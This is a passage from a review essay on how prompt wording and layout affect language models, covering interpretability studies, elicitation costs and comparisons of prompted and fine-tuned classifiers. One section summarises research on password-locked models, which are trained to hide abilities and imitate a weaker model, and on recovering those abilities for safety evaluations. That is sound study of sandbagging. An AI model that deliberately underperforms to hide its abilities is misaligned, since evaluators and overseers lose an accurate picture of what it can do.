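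Consistent examples should make the exact instruction less important. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) supports this with theory and with measurements of how strongly the instruction's tokens affect the output. The effect was small or faded as examples accumulated, but it persisted and even grew when the prompt contained inconsistent, incorrect instructions.

None of these experiments changes only the layout of the prompt. A new separator might weaken the task signal as a new wording does, but Yang and colleagues compared prompt styles and wordings without testing separators on their own.

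### Why another study found mostly different heads

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) also compared instructions with examples, but found that the two mostly used different heads. It used function vectors, an earlier method for extracting a task from a model's activity. Researchers start with example prompts whose answers have been shuffled, so that the prompts no longer show the task. They insert one head's average output from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. After repeating this for every head, they add up the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effect to get the function vector. Adding this vector to the hidden state a third of the way through the network can make the model do the task without instructions.

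Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions, using unrelated text in place of the shuffled examples. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The 8-billion-parameter models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average, about a tenth of the observed overlap.

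The two studies can both be right because they select heads differently. Yang and colleagues chose heads whose output describes the task, while Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues compared both kinds in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found little overlap. A model may therefore use a shared description of the task along with other components that depend on the prompt style. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

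### The shift in the hidden state

A more general account comes from Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They treat the model as a smooth function that turns a hidden state h into the log-probability of an answer. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates such a function near one point by a straight line. If two versions of a prompt produce the hidden states h₀ and h₁, then

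log P(answer | h₁) − log P(answer | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the log-probability changes with each number in h₀. The dot product multiplies matching entries of g and the shift, then adds the results. Its size can't exceed the length of g times the length of the shift, so that product is an upper bound on the size of the approximate change.

The effect of a shift in the hidden state depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and g is (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5. A shift of (3, −4) has length 5 and changes the log-probability by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, the most the bound allows. This makes the answer about 12 times as probable. A shift of (4, 3) has the same length but changes the log-probability by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

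Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the shift in hidden states between templates grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose. They contrasted this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly moved images of the same class closer together. However, they scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. They can't have done the same for the language model, because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. Some of the growth in the language model may therefore reflect longer hidden states in later layers.

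If the account is right, models with a higher bound should tend to be more sensitive, although a high bound only allows a large change and doesn't mean one will occur. Within each model series, the average bound did rise with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often switching between two templates changes whether the model answers a question correctly. But each series had only two or three models. Liu and Chu also didn't compare the predicted change in log-probability with the actual change, and a straight-line approximation can be poor when the shift is large.

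They also replaced the hidden state from one version of the prompt with the hidden state from the other. On science questions with Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49 (a factor of 12 in probability) to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, and to 0.73 (a factor of 2) at three quarters. But copying the hidden state would bring the outputs closer together under almost any theory, especially near the end of the network, so this is weak support for the Taylor account in particular.

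The templates also introduce the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues described. Some templates end after the last option instead of with "Answer:", so the correct letter can become less probable without any other option overtaking it.

Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. The Brittlebench results only partly match this order, because padding hurt two small open models more than garbled words did.

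Sclar and colleagues tested how easily a prompt's format can be identified from the model's hidden state. They recorded LLaMA-2-7B's last hidden state before the answer for 10 formats and 1,000 items per task, then reduced it to its 100 main directions of variation. A classifier using these directions identified the format with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks. When it used only the top two directions, its accuracy differed between tasks and had a correlation of 0.42 with the performance spread across formats (0.56 with five examples in the prompt). This accuracy therefore accounts for about 18% to 31% of the variation in spread. Since the format was identifiable on every task, a trace of it in the hidden state isn't enough to cause a large spread. A large spread seems more likely when format is one of the main things that distinguish the hidden states.

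### Unstable combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested layout directly, on 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their five templates differed only in details such as capitals and separators. They measured how combinations of words in the question and options affect the log-odds of the right answer. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, the basic formula is

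I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds with the missing words masked. If the four values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the interaction is 1.5, which is the effect of having both words together. For more words, the formula adds and subtracts the log-odds for every subset.

In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a prompt asking which animal does not lay eggs turned a right answer into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two.

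Qin and colleagues' sensitivity score divides the change in each strong interaction by its average size under the two templates, then averages the results. The score can range from 0 to 2, and the models scored between 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). If every interaction grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5, the score would be 1.27. Scores were lower for larger models, instruction-tuned models, and models that use all their weights on every token. Worked examples also lowered scores, with the first example usually helping most. These factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words. This is compatible with Sclar and colleagues' finding that size, examples and tuning don't remove the spread in accuracy.

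The interactions add up exactly to the model's output, but this would be true of any function, so it doesn't show that the model computes its answers this way. The basic formula also amplifies noise. An interaction among k words combines 2^k outputs, so independent fluctuations of size σ in those outputs produce a fluctuation of 2^(k/2) × σ in the interaction, or 2σ for two words and 16σ for eight. Qin and colleagues attribute the instability of complex interactions to the models, but some of it may come from the formula. Still, models with lower scores gave more consistent answers, so the score reflects something about their behaviour.

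### When the information itself is harder to find

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, present evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge stays intact when the prompt changes and the model merely fails to use it. They used probes, small classifiers that read information from hidden states, to separate true statements from false ones in ten open models. They then altered the statements with typing errors, extra punctuation, unusual word order or translation. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance can't be explained by probes trained on clean text failing to transfer.

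On simple facts, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring at least 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5. The separation got worse as the model assigned the statements lower probability, which Haller and colleagues used as a measure of unfamiliarity. It declined about as steeply on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Translation lowered the score sharply without making the text less probable, so unfamiliarity measured this way doesn't fully explain the decline.

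These experiments didn't vary prompt layout, and a bad enough typing error can remove the fact from the prompt. A probe can also miss information stored elsewhere in the network. In other settings, models clearly retain the information even when they answer wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model gave the wrong candidate, a probe could still recover the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), hints that a mathematics problem might be unsolvable changed what models said about it much more often than they changed the models' internal representation of whether it was solvable. Models seem to fail both by losing information and by not using information they have, and nobody has measured how common each is when only the layout changes. Fine-tuning is another test, since an ability that returns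 after a little training was probably there before.

### From small open models to frontier models

| Study | What varied | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Prompt style and wording | 70 billion |
| Davidson and colleagues | Instructions or examples | 8 billion |
| Liu and Chu | Layout, wording and typing errors | 4 billion |
| Sclar and colleagues, hidden states | Layout | 7 billion |
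| Qin and colleagues | Mainly layout | 72 billion |
| Haller and colleagues | Typing errors, punctuation, word order and language | 70 billion |

In open models of these sizes, small changes to a prompt alter the internal computation, and a stronger task signal can repair some failures on simple tasks. One can't safely extrapolate these results to frontier models, because the trends with size conflict. Qin and colleagues found larger models more stable. Haller and colleagues tested Llama models and found that one type of probe degraded much faster at 70 billion parameters than at smaller sizes, while a measure based on the model's own true/false probabilities slightly favoured the larger models.

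Outside researchers usually can't see the hidden states of commercial frontier models, so they can't repeat most of these experiments on them. The experiments also mostly examine the next token or a very short answer, whereas a frontier model may write a long chain of reasoning first. It could use that reasoning to restate the task and recover from an awkward layout, or it could build on an early misreading. Yang and colleagues included two Qwen3 models trained to reason this way, but most of the tasks needed an answer of only a word or two.

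## How much work it takes to elicit an ability

When a model has an ability that some prompts don't bring out, someone has to find a prompt that does, or change the model so that more prompts do. This work, which researchers call elicitation, includes writing and testing prompts, choosing worked examples, adding tools and fine-tuning. The amount of work matters to the case against generic models, because a generic model that needs as much preparation for each task as a task-specific one loses much of its advantage.

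### What goes into the cost

For one task and one model, the cost is roughly

The work it takes to elicit an ability can be expressed as the sum of three monetary costs. The cost of running the model is the number of prompts tried, times the number of examples per prompt, times the price of a run. The cost of labelling is the number of labelled examples times the price of a label. The cost of expert work is the number of hours worked times the hourly pay.

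Suppose a developer spends five hours writing 20 prompts and tests each on the same 200 labelled examples. That makes 4,000 runs, which cost $4 at a tenth of a cent each. If labelling an example takes 30 seconds and everyone earns $30 an hour, the labels cost $50 and the writing costs $150. In this invented example, computation accounts for only $4 of the $204 total. Fifty such tasks would cost about $10,000. When the model changes, the developer can reuse the labels but has to rerun the tests and perhaps write new prompts.

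### How luck picks the winner

Using fewer labeled examples makes it harder to tell which prompt is best. Suppose that ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and that a developer scores each on a separate set of 50 examples. Each score has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the highest of the ten scores will average about 88%. A developer who reports that score overstates the prompt's accuracy by about 8 points and has gained nothing from the search.

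Testing all the prompts on the same 50 examples reduces the bias in the best score. If any two prompts disagree on 8% of the examples, the best score averages about 84%. Scoring the best prompt again on new examples removes the bias but requires more labels.

Real differences between prompts are also hard to detect with so few examples. If two prompts have true accuracies of 80% and 85% and disagree on 15% of examples, the difference measured on 50 examples has a standard error of 5.4 points, which is larger than the true difference of 5 points. Halving the standard error to about 2.7 points takes 200 examples.

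### The labels behind "few-shot"

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) argued that research on few-shot prompting had used many labelled examples that it did not count. A researcher may have chosen a prompt with only five examples because it scored well on hundreds of others. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is an extreme case. Its developers tuned their prompts and label names on the 1.28 million labelled images of the ImageNet training set, then reported "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet. They attributed a gain of 5% to the prompts alone.

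To test how well prompt selection works without extra labels, Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the five examples that would go into them. For cross-validation, one of their two methods, they held out each example in turn, put the other four in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave to the held-out answer. For the other, minimum description length, they added the examples one by one and measured how well the model predicted each from those before it. They tested nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual statement, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind.

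Both methods did only a little better than picking a prompt at random. The chosen prompts closed 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and scored 5 to 7 points below the best. For most model sizes, a prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases it lost around 13 points. Perez and colleagues found no clear improvement from more computation or from using up to 40 examples, in tests on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

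Part of the gap to the best prompt is probably luck. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its test accuracy, estimated from 120 examples per kind of statement, so its score is biased upward, like that of the winner among the ten equal prompts. The weak advantage over a random choice doesn't depend on this bias.

Fine-tuning on very little data has the same problem. ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 labelled examples, averaged 77.2% on eight language tasks when Perez and colleagues chose two of its training settings using validation data. When they chose the settings using only the 32 examples, it averaged about 73%, slightly less than with random settings. They recommend counting every label that influenced any decision, including the choice of prompt, and comparing prompting with supervised training that uses the same number of labels.

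### What a search costs and what it gains

Sclar and colleagues searched through 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for under ten dollars per task on average, but the search drew on a pool of 1,000 labelled items for each task. For a task with no existing dataset, labelling that many items would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each.

How many formats to test is partly a matter of judgment. When Sclar and colleagues went from 10 random formats to 20, they could expect the spread to grow by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Some of that growth comes from finding worse formats, which helps measure risk but doesn't help anyone who only wants a good prompt.

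Much of the available gain may come from one simple change. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) retested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public suite that usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. They compared that prompt with others made using DSPy, a program that builds prompts from standard parts and can optimise them automatically. The table gives averages over all models and benchmarks.

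| Prompt | Labelled examples available for choosing it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | none | 60.5% |
| Same instruction in DSPy's layout | none | 61.4% |
| DSPy's layout with a request to reason first | none | 66.2% |
| Automatically optimised | 70 to over 9,000 per benchmark | 66.3% |

Asking models to reason before answering produced almost all of the improvement, and it takes no labels and hardly any expert time. The optimisers tried 13 to 16 combinations of instructions and examples per task and added only a tenth of a point. They could also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, one optimiser had only 35 examples for building prompts and 35 for comparing them. The prompt it chose for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5%, while the request to reason scored 68.5%. With so few examples for comparison, a poor prompt can easily score highest.

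DSPy's layout had a small effect on average but a large one in some cases. On the science questions in GPQA, it raised o3 Mini's score from 57.6% to 66.6% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 40.4% to 55.8%. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 84.0% to 77.3%. Aali and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so some of these changes may come from scoring. Using the best prompt for each model changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

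### Repairing the sensitivity

A developer can also try to make the format matter less, instead of looking for a good one. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods for doing this on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used 52 tasks with 10 formats per task, and varied the formats in the same ways as Sclar and colleagues. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

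Batch calibration needs no labels and almost no extra computation. It averages each class's log-probability over a batch of inputs and subtracts that average from every prediction, which removes a general preference for one class. A template ensemble averages the probabilities over several formats, as Voronov and colleagues did. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights, here on examples in many formats.

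| Method | Models whose spread fell significantly | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all 8 |
| Template ensemble | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA with varied formats | 1 of 8 (and 1 rose) | Much higher |

A fourth method, which penalises answers that change when random tokens in the input change, ranked last in predictive performance. The fifth adds a penalty to LoRA training for giving different answers under different formats. It did worse than plain LoRA on both accuracy and spread.

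The template ensemble gave disappointing results because one bad format could pull down the whole average. Voronov and colleagues got much better results from averaging, so the benefit probably depends on which templates are included. LoRA training on labelled examples made the models much more accurate but left the spread between formats about the same for most of them, which is a reason for caution in the comparison with task-specific models.

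Some gains disappeared when the data changed. Seleznyov and colleagues removed test examples until 90% of those left belonged to one class, then ranked the methods by a measure that corrects for unequal classes. Batch calibration fell from an average rank of 2.6 to 3.2, behind the uncorrected baseline at 2.7. The method implicitly assumes the classes are about equally common, so it treats a real majority as a bias. LoRA kept its average rank of 1.7, although its scores fell too. New combinations of familiar separators and labels made little difference to LoRA, but it was less accurate than the baseline after training on a different dataset.

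On 10 of the tasks, the comparison also included two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, whose spreads averaged 3.2 and 4.5 points, compared with 16 and 19 for two of the small open models. A majority vote over several formats, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, reduced the larger models' spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points. If these tests also used 10 formats and 1,000 items, chance alone would produce a spread of about 2 to 5 points, so there may have been little real sensitivity to remove on a typical task. On individual tasks, though, the spread reached 8 to 10 points.

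### Training on many phrasings

Methods applied when the model is used have to be set up again for each task. Sadrieh instead looked for a way to build stability into the model once. His templates came from a public collection of human-written prompts and differ in wording and structure, so his results are only indirect evidence about layout.

He found that 54% of the variability per example comes from the interaction of template and example. To calculate this share, he measured the gap between the best and worst template on each example and averaged it over the examples. He then divided the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores on the whole dataset by that figure, and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose a model answers only questions 1 and 2 of four correctly with template A, and only questions 3 and 4 with template B. The gap is complete on every question but zero overall,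 so the share is 100%. Searching for the best template can't fix such a case, because both templates are equally good on average. The measure probably overstates the interaction, since a single odd answer among 15 templates counts as a full gap. The share was also lower in larger models, falling from 66% to 41% between the two Qwen models but only slightly between the two Llama models.

Sadrieh then studied training a model on several phrasings of the same example. Each phrasing yields a gradient, which is a proposed change to every weight. For 57% of the weights in a small Llama model, at least two phrasings gave changes in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size. His method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest changes. For each weight, it then compares the total size of the positive changes with that of the negative ones and averages only the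 group with the larger total. If three phrasings give changes of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, ordinary averaging gives +0.2, while Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.3 and gives +0.45.

He trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 new ones. In the two small models (0.6 and 1 billion parameters), where he trained all the weights, this method and a close variant nearly halved the variance across templates on examples that the model solved with at least one template. Accuracy rose in the 0.6-billion-parameter model but fell somewhat in the 1-billion-parameter one. The advantage disappeared in two 8-billion-parameter models, which he trained with LoRA. He suggests that the LoRA updates for different phrasings don't share a set of coordinates, so a rule that compares them weight by weight doesn't work well.

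Sadrieh inspected six of the most variable examples. The new method gave the same answer under every template in four of them, but one of those answers was wrong. Performance with the worst template for a dataset hardly improved. Training took six to ten hours, using one high-end GPU for the small models and four for the larger ones. That is a lot of computation for a single task, but little per task if the stability carries over to hundreds.

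### Abilities that prompting misses

Fine-tuning can also reveal whether a model already had an ability. To test this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform at their full ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much performance returned.

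A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A single one often sufficed for tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked performance on other kinds too. Results were similar when a particular layout of questions and answers replaced the password, which makes the experiment an extreme and deliberate case of format sensitivity.

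Recovery was less certain without good demonstrations. Training on a weaker model's answers restored only part of the performance, however many answers were used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, often worked, but made little progress when the model almost never answered correctly. These limits matter for safety evaluations, in which developers want to know the most a model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested some abilities of Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that imperfect demonstrations weaken the conclusions from such a test.

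Abilities that training has hidden may be easier to recover than abilities a model fails to use for other reasons. In a toy setting, models that learned to hide an ability from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later.

### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. If A(t, f) is the accuracy on task t under prompt f, then ability in this sense is the highest accuracy over all reasonable prompts, and for any one of them

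A(t, f) ≤ highest A(t, f′) over all reasonable prompts f′.

A model's score is only a lower bound on its ability, because another prompt might raise it. Nobody can try every prompt, so failure under all the known ones doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. But the model is less likely to have the ability if it also fails after fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

The bound applies to true accuracy, which a measured score only estimates. If a model answers 40 of 50 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 67% to 89%. A score no better than guessing is not evidence of ability. If a prompt was chosen because it scored best among many, its score on the examples used to choose it is too high, so the bound should be calculated from its score on fresh examples.

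A model's accuracy with one prompt is a lower bound on its ability, but it can still be the right number for someone who has already built a product around that prompt. That is the accuracy they will get, even if a better prompt might have achieved more.

### When the model changes

A prompt that works well can stop working when the provider updates the model. In 2023, three researchers compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishing a model's capabilities, which come mainly from its expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change cheaply and often.

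In one of the tests, the models had to say whether a number was prime, and all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. Neither checked the divisors, and on the two sets together all four versions were about equally bad. What had looked like a collapse in mathematical ability was a change in the answer GPT-4 usually gave. In a programming test, the newer GPT-4 had started to add other text around its code. The test checked only whether the whole output would run, so it counted these answers as failures whether or not the code was correct.

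In slides for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed "slightly different prompts" to elicit it. This is plausible for the programming test, where a firmer request for only code might have restored the score, though their essay doesn't report trying one. It can't be true of the prime number test, because neither version had shown the ability.

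The difference between lost ability and changed behaviour may matter little to developers, since their software breaks in either case. At the time, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, so anyone who had carefully tuned a prompt had to expect to retune it.

### Whether newer models need less prompting

If newer models did their best under any sensible prompt, eliciting their abilities would take less work. Results from Aali and colleagues are partial evidence that they do. With the best prompt for each model, Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points over HELM's fixed prompt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 5.0. The reasoning model o3 Mini gained only 2.3, all of it from the change of layout. Asking it to reason first made almost no difference, presumably because it already does so without being told.

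A more direct test compares older and newer models from the same developer. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) does this for three pairs of models on 195 Python functions. The table gives the number of functions solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Plain instruction | Two worked examples | Request to reason step by step | Examples of right and wrong reasoning |
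|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 |

Worked examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, but they helped the newer Qwen model and not the older one. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently across generations in each model family. But the differences are small for a test of this size. If two prompts give different results on a tenth of the functions, the difference between their totals has a standard error of about 4 functions, and repeating the runs on the same functions doesn't reduce it much. Mistral Large is also many times bigger than Mistral 7B, so size as well as generation could explain a difference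 between them.

Two studies using GSM8K find clearer signs that the benefit of prompting is declining. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that asking models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason step by step still helped, but far less than earlier work had reported. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested an elaborate prompt with rules against common-sense errors. The prompt improved GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered that of a more advanced model, which followed the rules too literally. Strong models already score well above 90% on this benchmark, so a prompt can lower their accuracy much more than it can raise it.

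Other results go the opposite way. In *PromptFlow* (2025), automatic prompt optimisation improved the reasoning model QwQ-32B more than the non-reasoning Qwen-Max, both at classifying texts and at finding names in them. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also found that optimised prompts improved scientific reasoning, though the gains depended on the model. Telling a model to "think step by step" seems to be helping less as models are trained to do so by default. Developers can't as easily train in the requirements of a particular task, because those depend on what the user wants.

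## Prompted generic models compared with fine-tuned models

Comparing a generic model with a task-specific model on the same tasks shows whether sensitivity to its prompt makes the generic model a worse choice.

### The case against replacement

In a position paper for ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, Rogers and Luccioni disputed the common claims that large language models are robust and achieve the best results available. Models like BERT, a 2018 language model that developers fine-tune for each task, often learned shortcuts based on the accidental regularities in training data that worried Brown and colleagues. Rogers and Luccioni argued that newer models still take shortcuts and that prompting has added another robustness problem.

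Rogers and Luccioni also pointed out that "state of the art" had come to refer to both few-shot and fine-tuned results. A few-shot model hasn't been trained on the task, so one would expect it to do worse than the same model after fine-tuning, yet papers presenting new models often reported only few-shot scores. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, few-shot GPT-3 averaged 71.8, while RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, averaged 84.6 after fine-tuning. Those scores are now outdated, and Rogers and Luccioni concluded only that the better approach depends on the case.

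The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) had reached a harsher verdict in *GPT-3*, a post written just after the GPT-3 paper came out. On SuperGLUE, one example in the prompt helped but further examples added little, so nostalgebraist saw little sign that the model was learning from the prompt. The arithmetic tests were puzzling too, because they put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and a model that can add gains nothing from the fiftieth. In the comments, nostalgebraist expected people with a practical task always to prefer fine-tuning, which already drew out a model's knowledge well, even with small datasets. A reader replied that someone had since closed half the gap on WiC, a word-meaning test, just by rewriting the prompt.

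Later, nostalgebraist stood by most of the critique but admitted having assumed that "obviously" nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice. That forecast about usage was wrong, but people may choose prompting for its convenience rather than its accuracy.

### Eight meanings of "replace"

Rezaee gives the most detailed argument, in a review that separates eight claims and covers 186 papers on tables, graphs, time series, images and five other kinds of data. Specialised architectures for such data have built-in assumptions about its structure. A graph neural network, for example, gives the same result whatever order the nodes come in. Rezaee asks whether a language model can pick up such assumptions from a description or from examples, and finds no evidence that language models can generally replace specialised architectures that holds up under a direct test.

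| Sense of "replace" | What the language model has to do | Rezaee's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Match the accuracy | Sometimes, when labels are very scarce |
| Statistical | Learn from as few examples | Not established |
| Computational | Use as little computation for equal accuracy | No |
| Robustness | Hold up on altered or unfamiliar inputs | No |
| Structural | Exploit the structure of the data | No |
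| Practical | Match cost, speed and calibration in use | No |
| Universal | Handle many kinds of task without redesign | Partly |
| Orchestration | Select and direct specialised models | Yes, increasingly |

The universal sense is the closest to what Brown and colleagues claimed for GPT-3, and Rezaee calls it language's one genuine structural advantage.

Format sensitivity is evidence in the structural sense. In one experiment the review cites, researchers changed only how the prompt described the graph in text, keeping the graph, task and model the same. Accuracy moved by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task. A model can generate an explanation that node order is irrelevant and still change its answer when the order changes. When the same group supplied the graph through a trained encoder instead of text, accuracy rose by up to 73 points, and Rezaee concludes that the textual format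 had been the bottleneck. Descriptions of a graph can differ in wording as well as layout, so these figures don't isolate the effect of layout.

Researchers removed the language model from three time-series forecasting systems. The remaining parts did as well as or better than the full systems in most comparisons, and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. Other results favour language models. They can beat standard methods on tables with only a handful of labelled rows, although the advantage fades as the number of labelled rows grows. A model trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text also beat graph networks on several chemistry tasks.

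The review has clear limits. One person screened the papers, 40% of them are preprints, and only 4 of its 12 main comparisons reported or controlled the computation used. It also doesn't cover ordinary text classification, where most of the debate about fine-tuning is. Its argument supports architectures with the right structure built in, which is different from fine-tuning a language model. Rezaee cites a study in which fine-tuning did not simply remove a language model's sensitivity to relabelled graphs.

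### Head-to-head results on text

In 2024, fine-tuned models seemed to outperform prompted generic models easily. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with five small models fine-tuned on roughly 1,200 to 7,800 labelled texts per task. Most of the small models were encoders, which turn a text into numbers for a classification layer instead of writing an answer. Each fine-tuned model ran with three random seeds, and each prompted model with one final prompt per task.

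| Task | Best fine-tuned model | Best of the three prompted models | Always choosing the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of economic news | 92% | 87% | 73% |
| Tweets for or against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court | 94% | 61% | 50% |
| Anger in German political texts | 89% | 20% | 71% |
| Nationalist parties' positions on the EU | 92% | 38% | 83% |

The result for economic news is plausible, but the others probably understate what the prompted models could do. The anger task has two classes, so reversing every answer would raise the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude from 15% to 85%. Accuracy so far below chance most likely means that the labels got swapped somewhere. The published prompt for the tweets asks about the stance "towards the given text" and never mentions Kavanaugh. In the EU task, 83% of the texts belong to a class for criticism of EU policies and demands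 for reform, but the prompt called this class "Pro-Leave demands", even though a party can want to reform the EU without demanding to leave it.

A better prompt might have fixed these faults of wording. But they also point to an advantage of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model learns what each class means from examples, so it doesn't depend on the user's description. Someone who misdescribes a task in a prompt may not notice until they check the model's answers against labelled texts.

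The results are closer with later models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed items against false alarms within each class, then averages across the classes.

| Benchmark | Training labels | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
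|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of short phrases) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia (14 topic classes) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

The prompted model scored higher than the encoders on film reviews and tied with them on short phrases, without training on the tens of thousands of labels that the encoders used. Valdes Gonzalez used one prompt template throughout to reduce the effect of prompt sensitivity, so the reported variation of at most 0.25 points for the prompted models comes only from repeating identical prompts. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4o's score on SST-2 from 87.0 to 90.5, a bigger change than any of the gaps in the table.

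Fine-tuning may have a greater advantage on specialised subjects. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models outperformed general models 100 to 6,000 times their size on texts about political conflict.

In a much broader comparison that appeared in November 2026, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the methods used in 24 published papers with Jev, a generic model from TypeSafe. Jev is a typed decision model, a new kind of product that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Šuppa and Kopčan wrote one question per task from the original paper's definitions and fixed its wording before running any test items.

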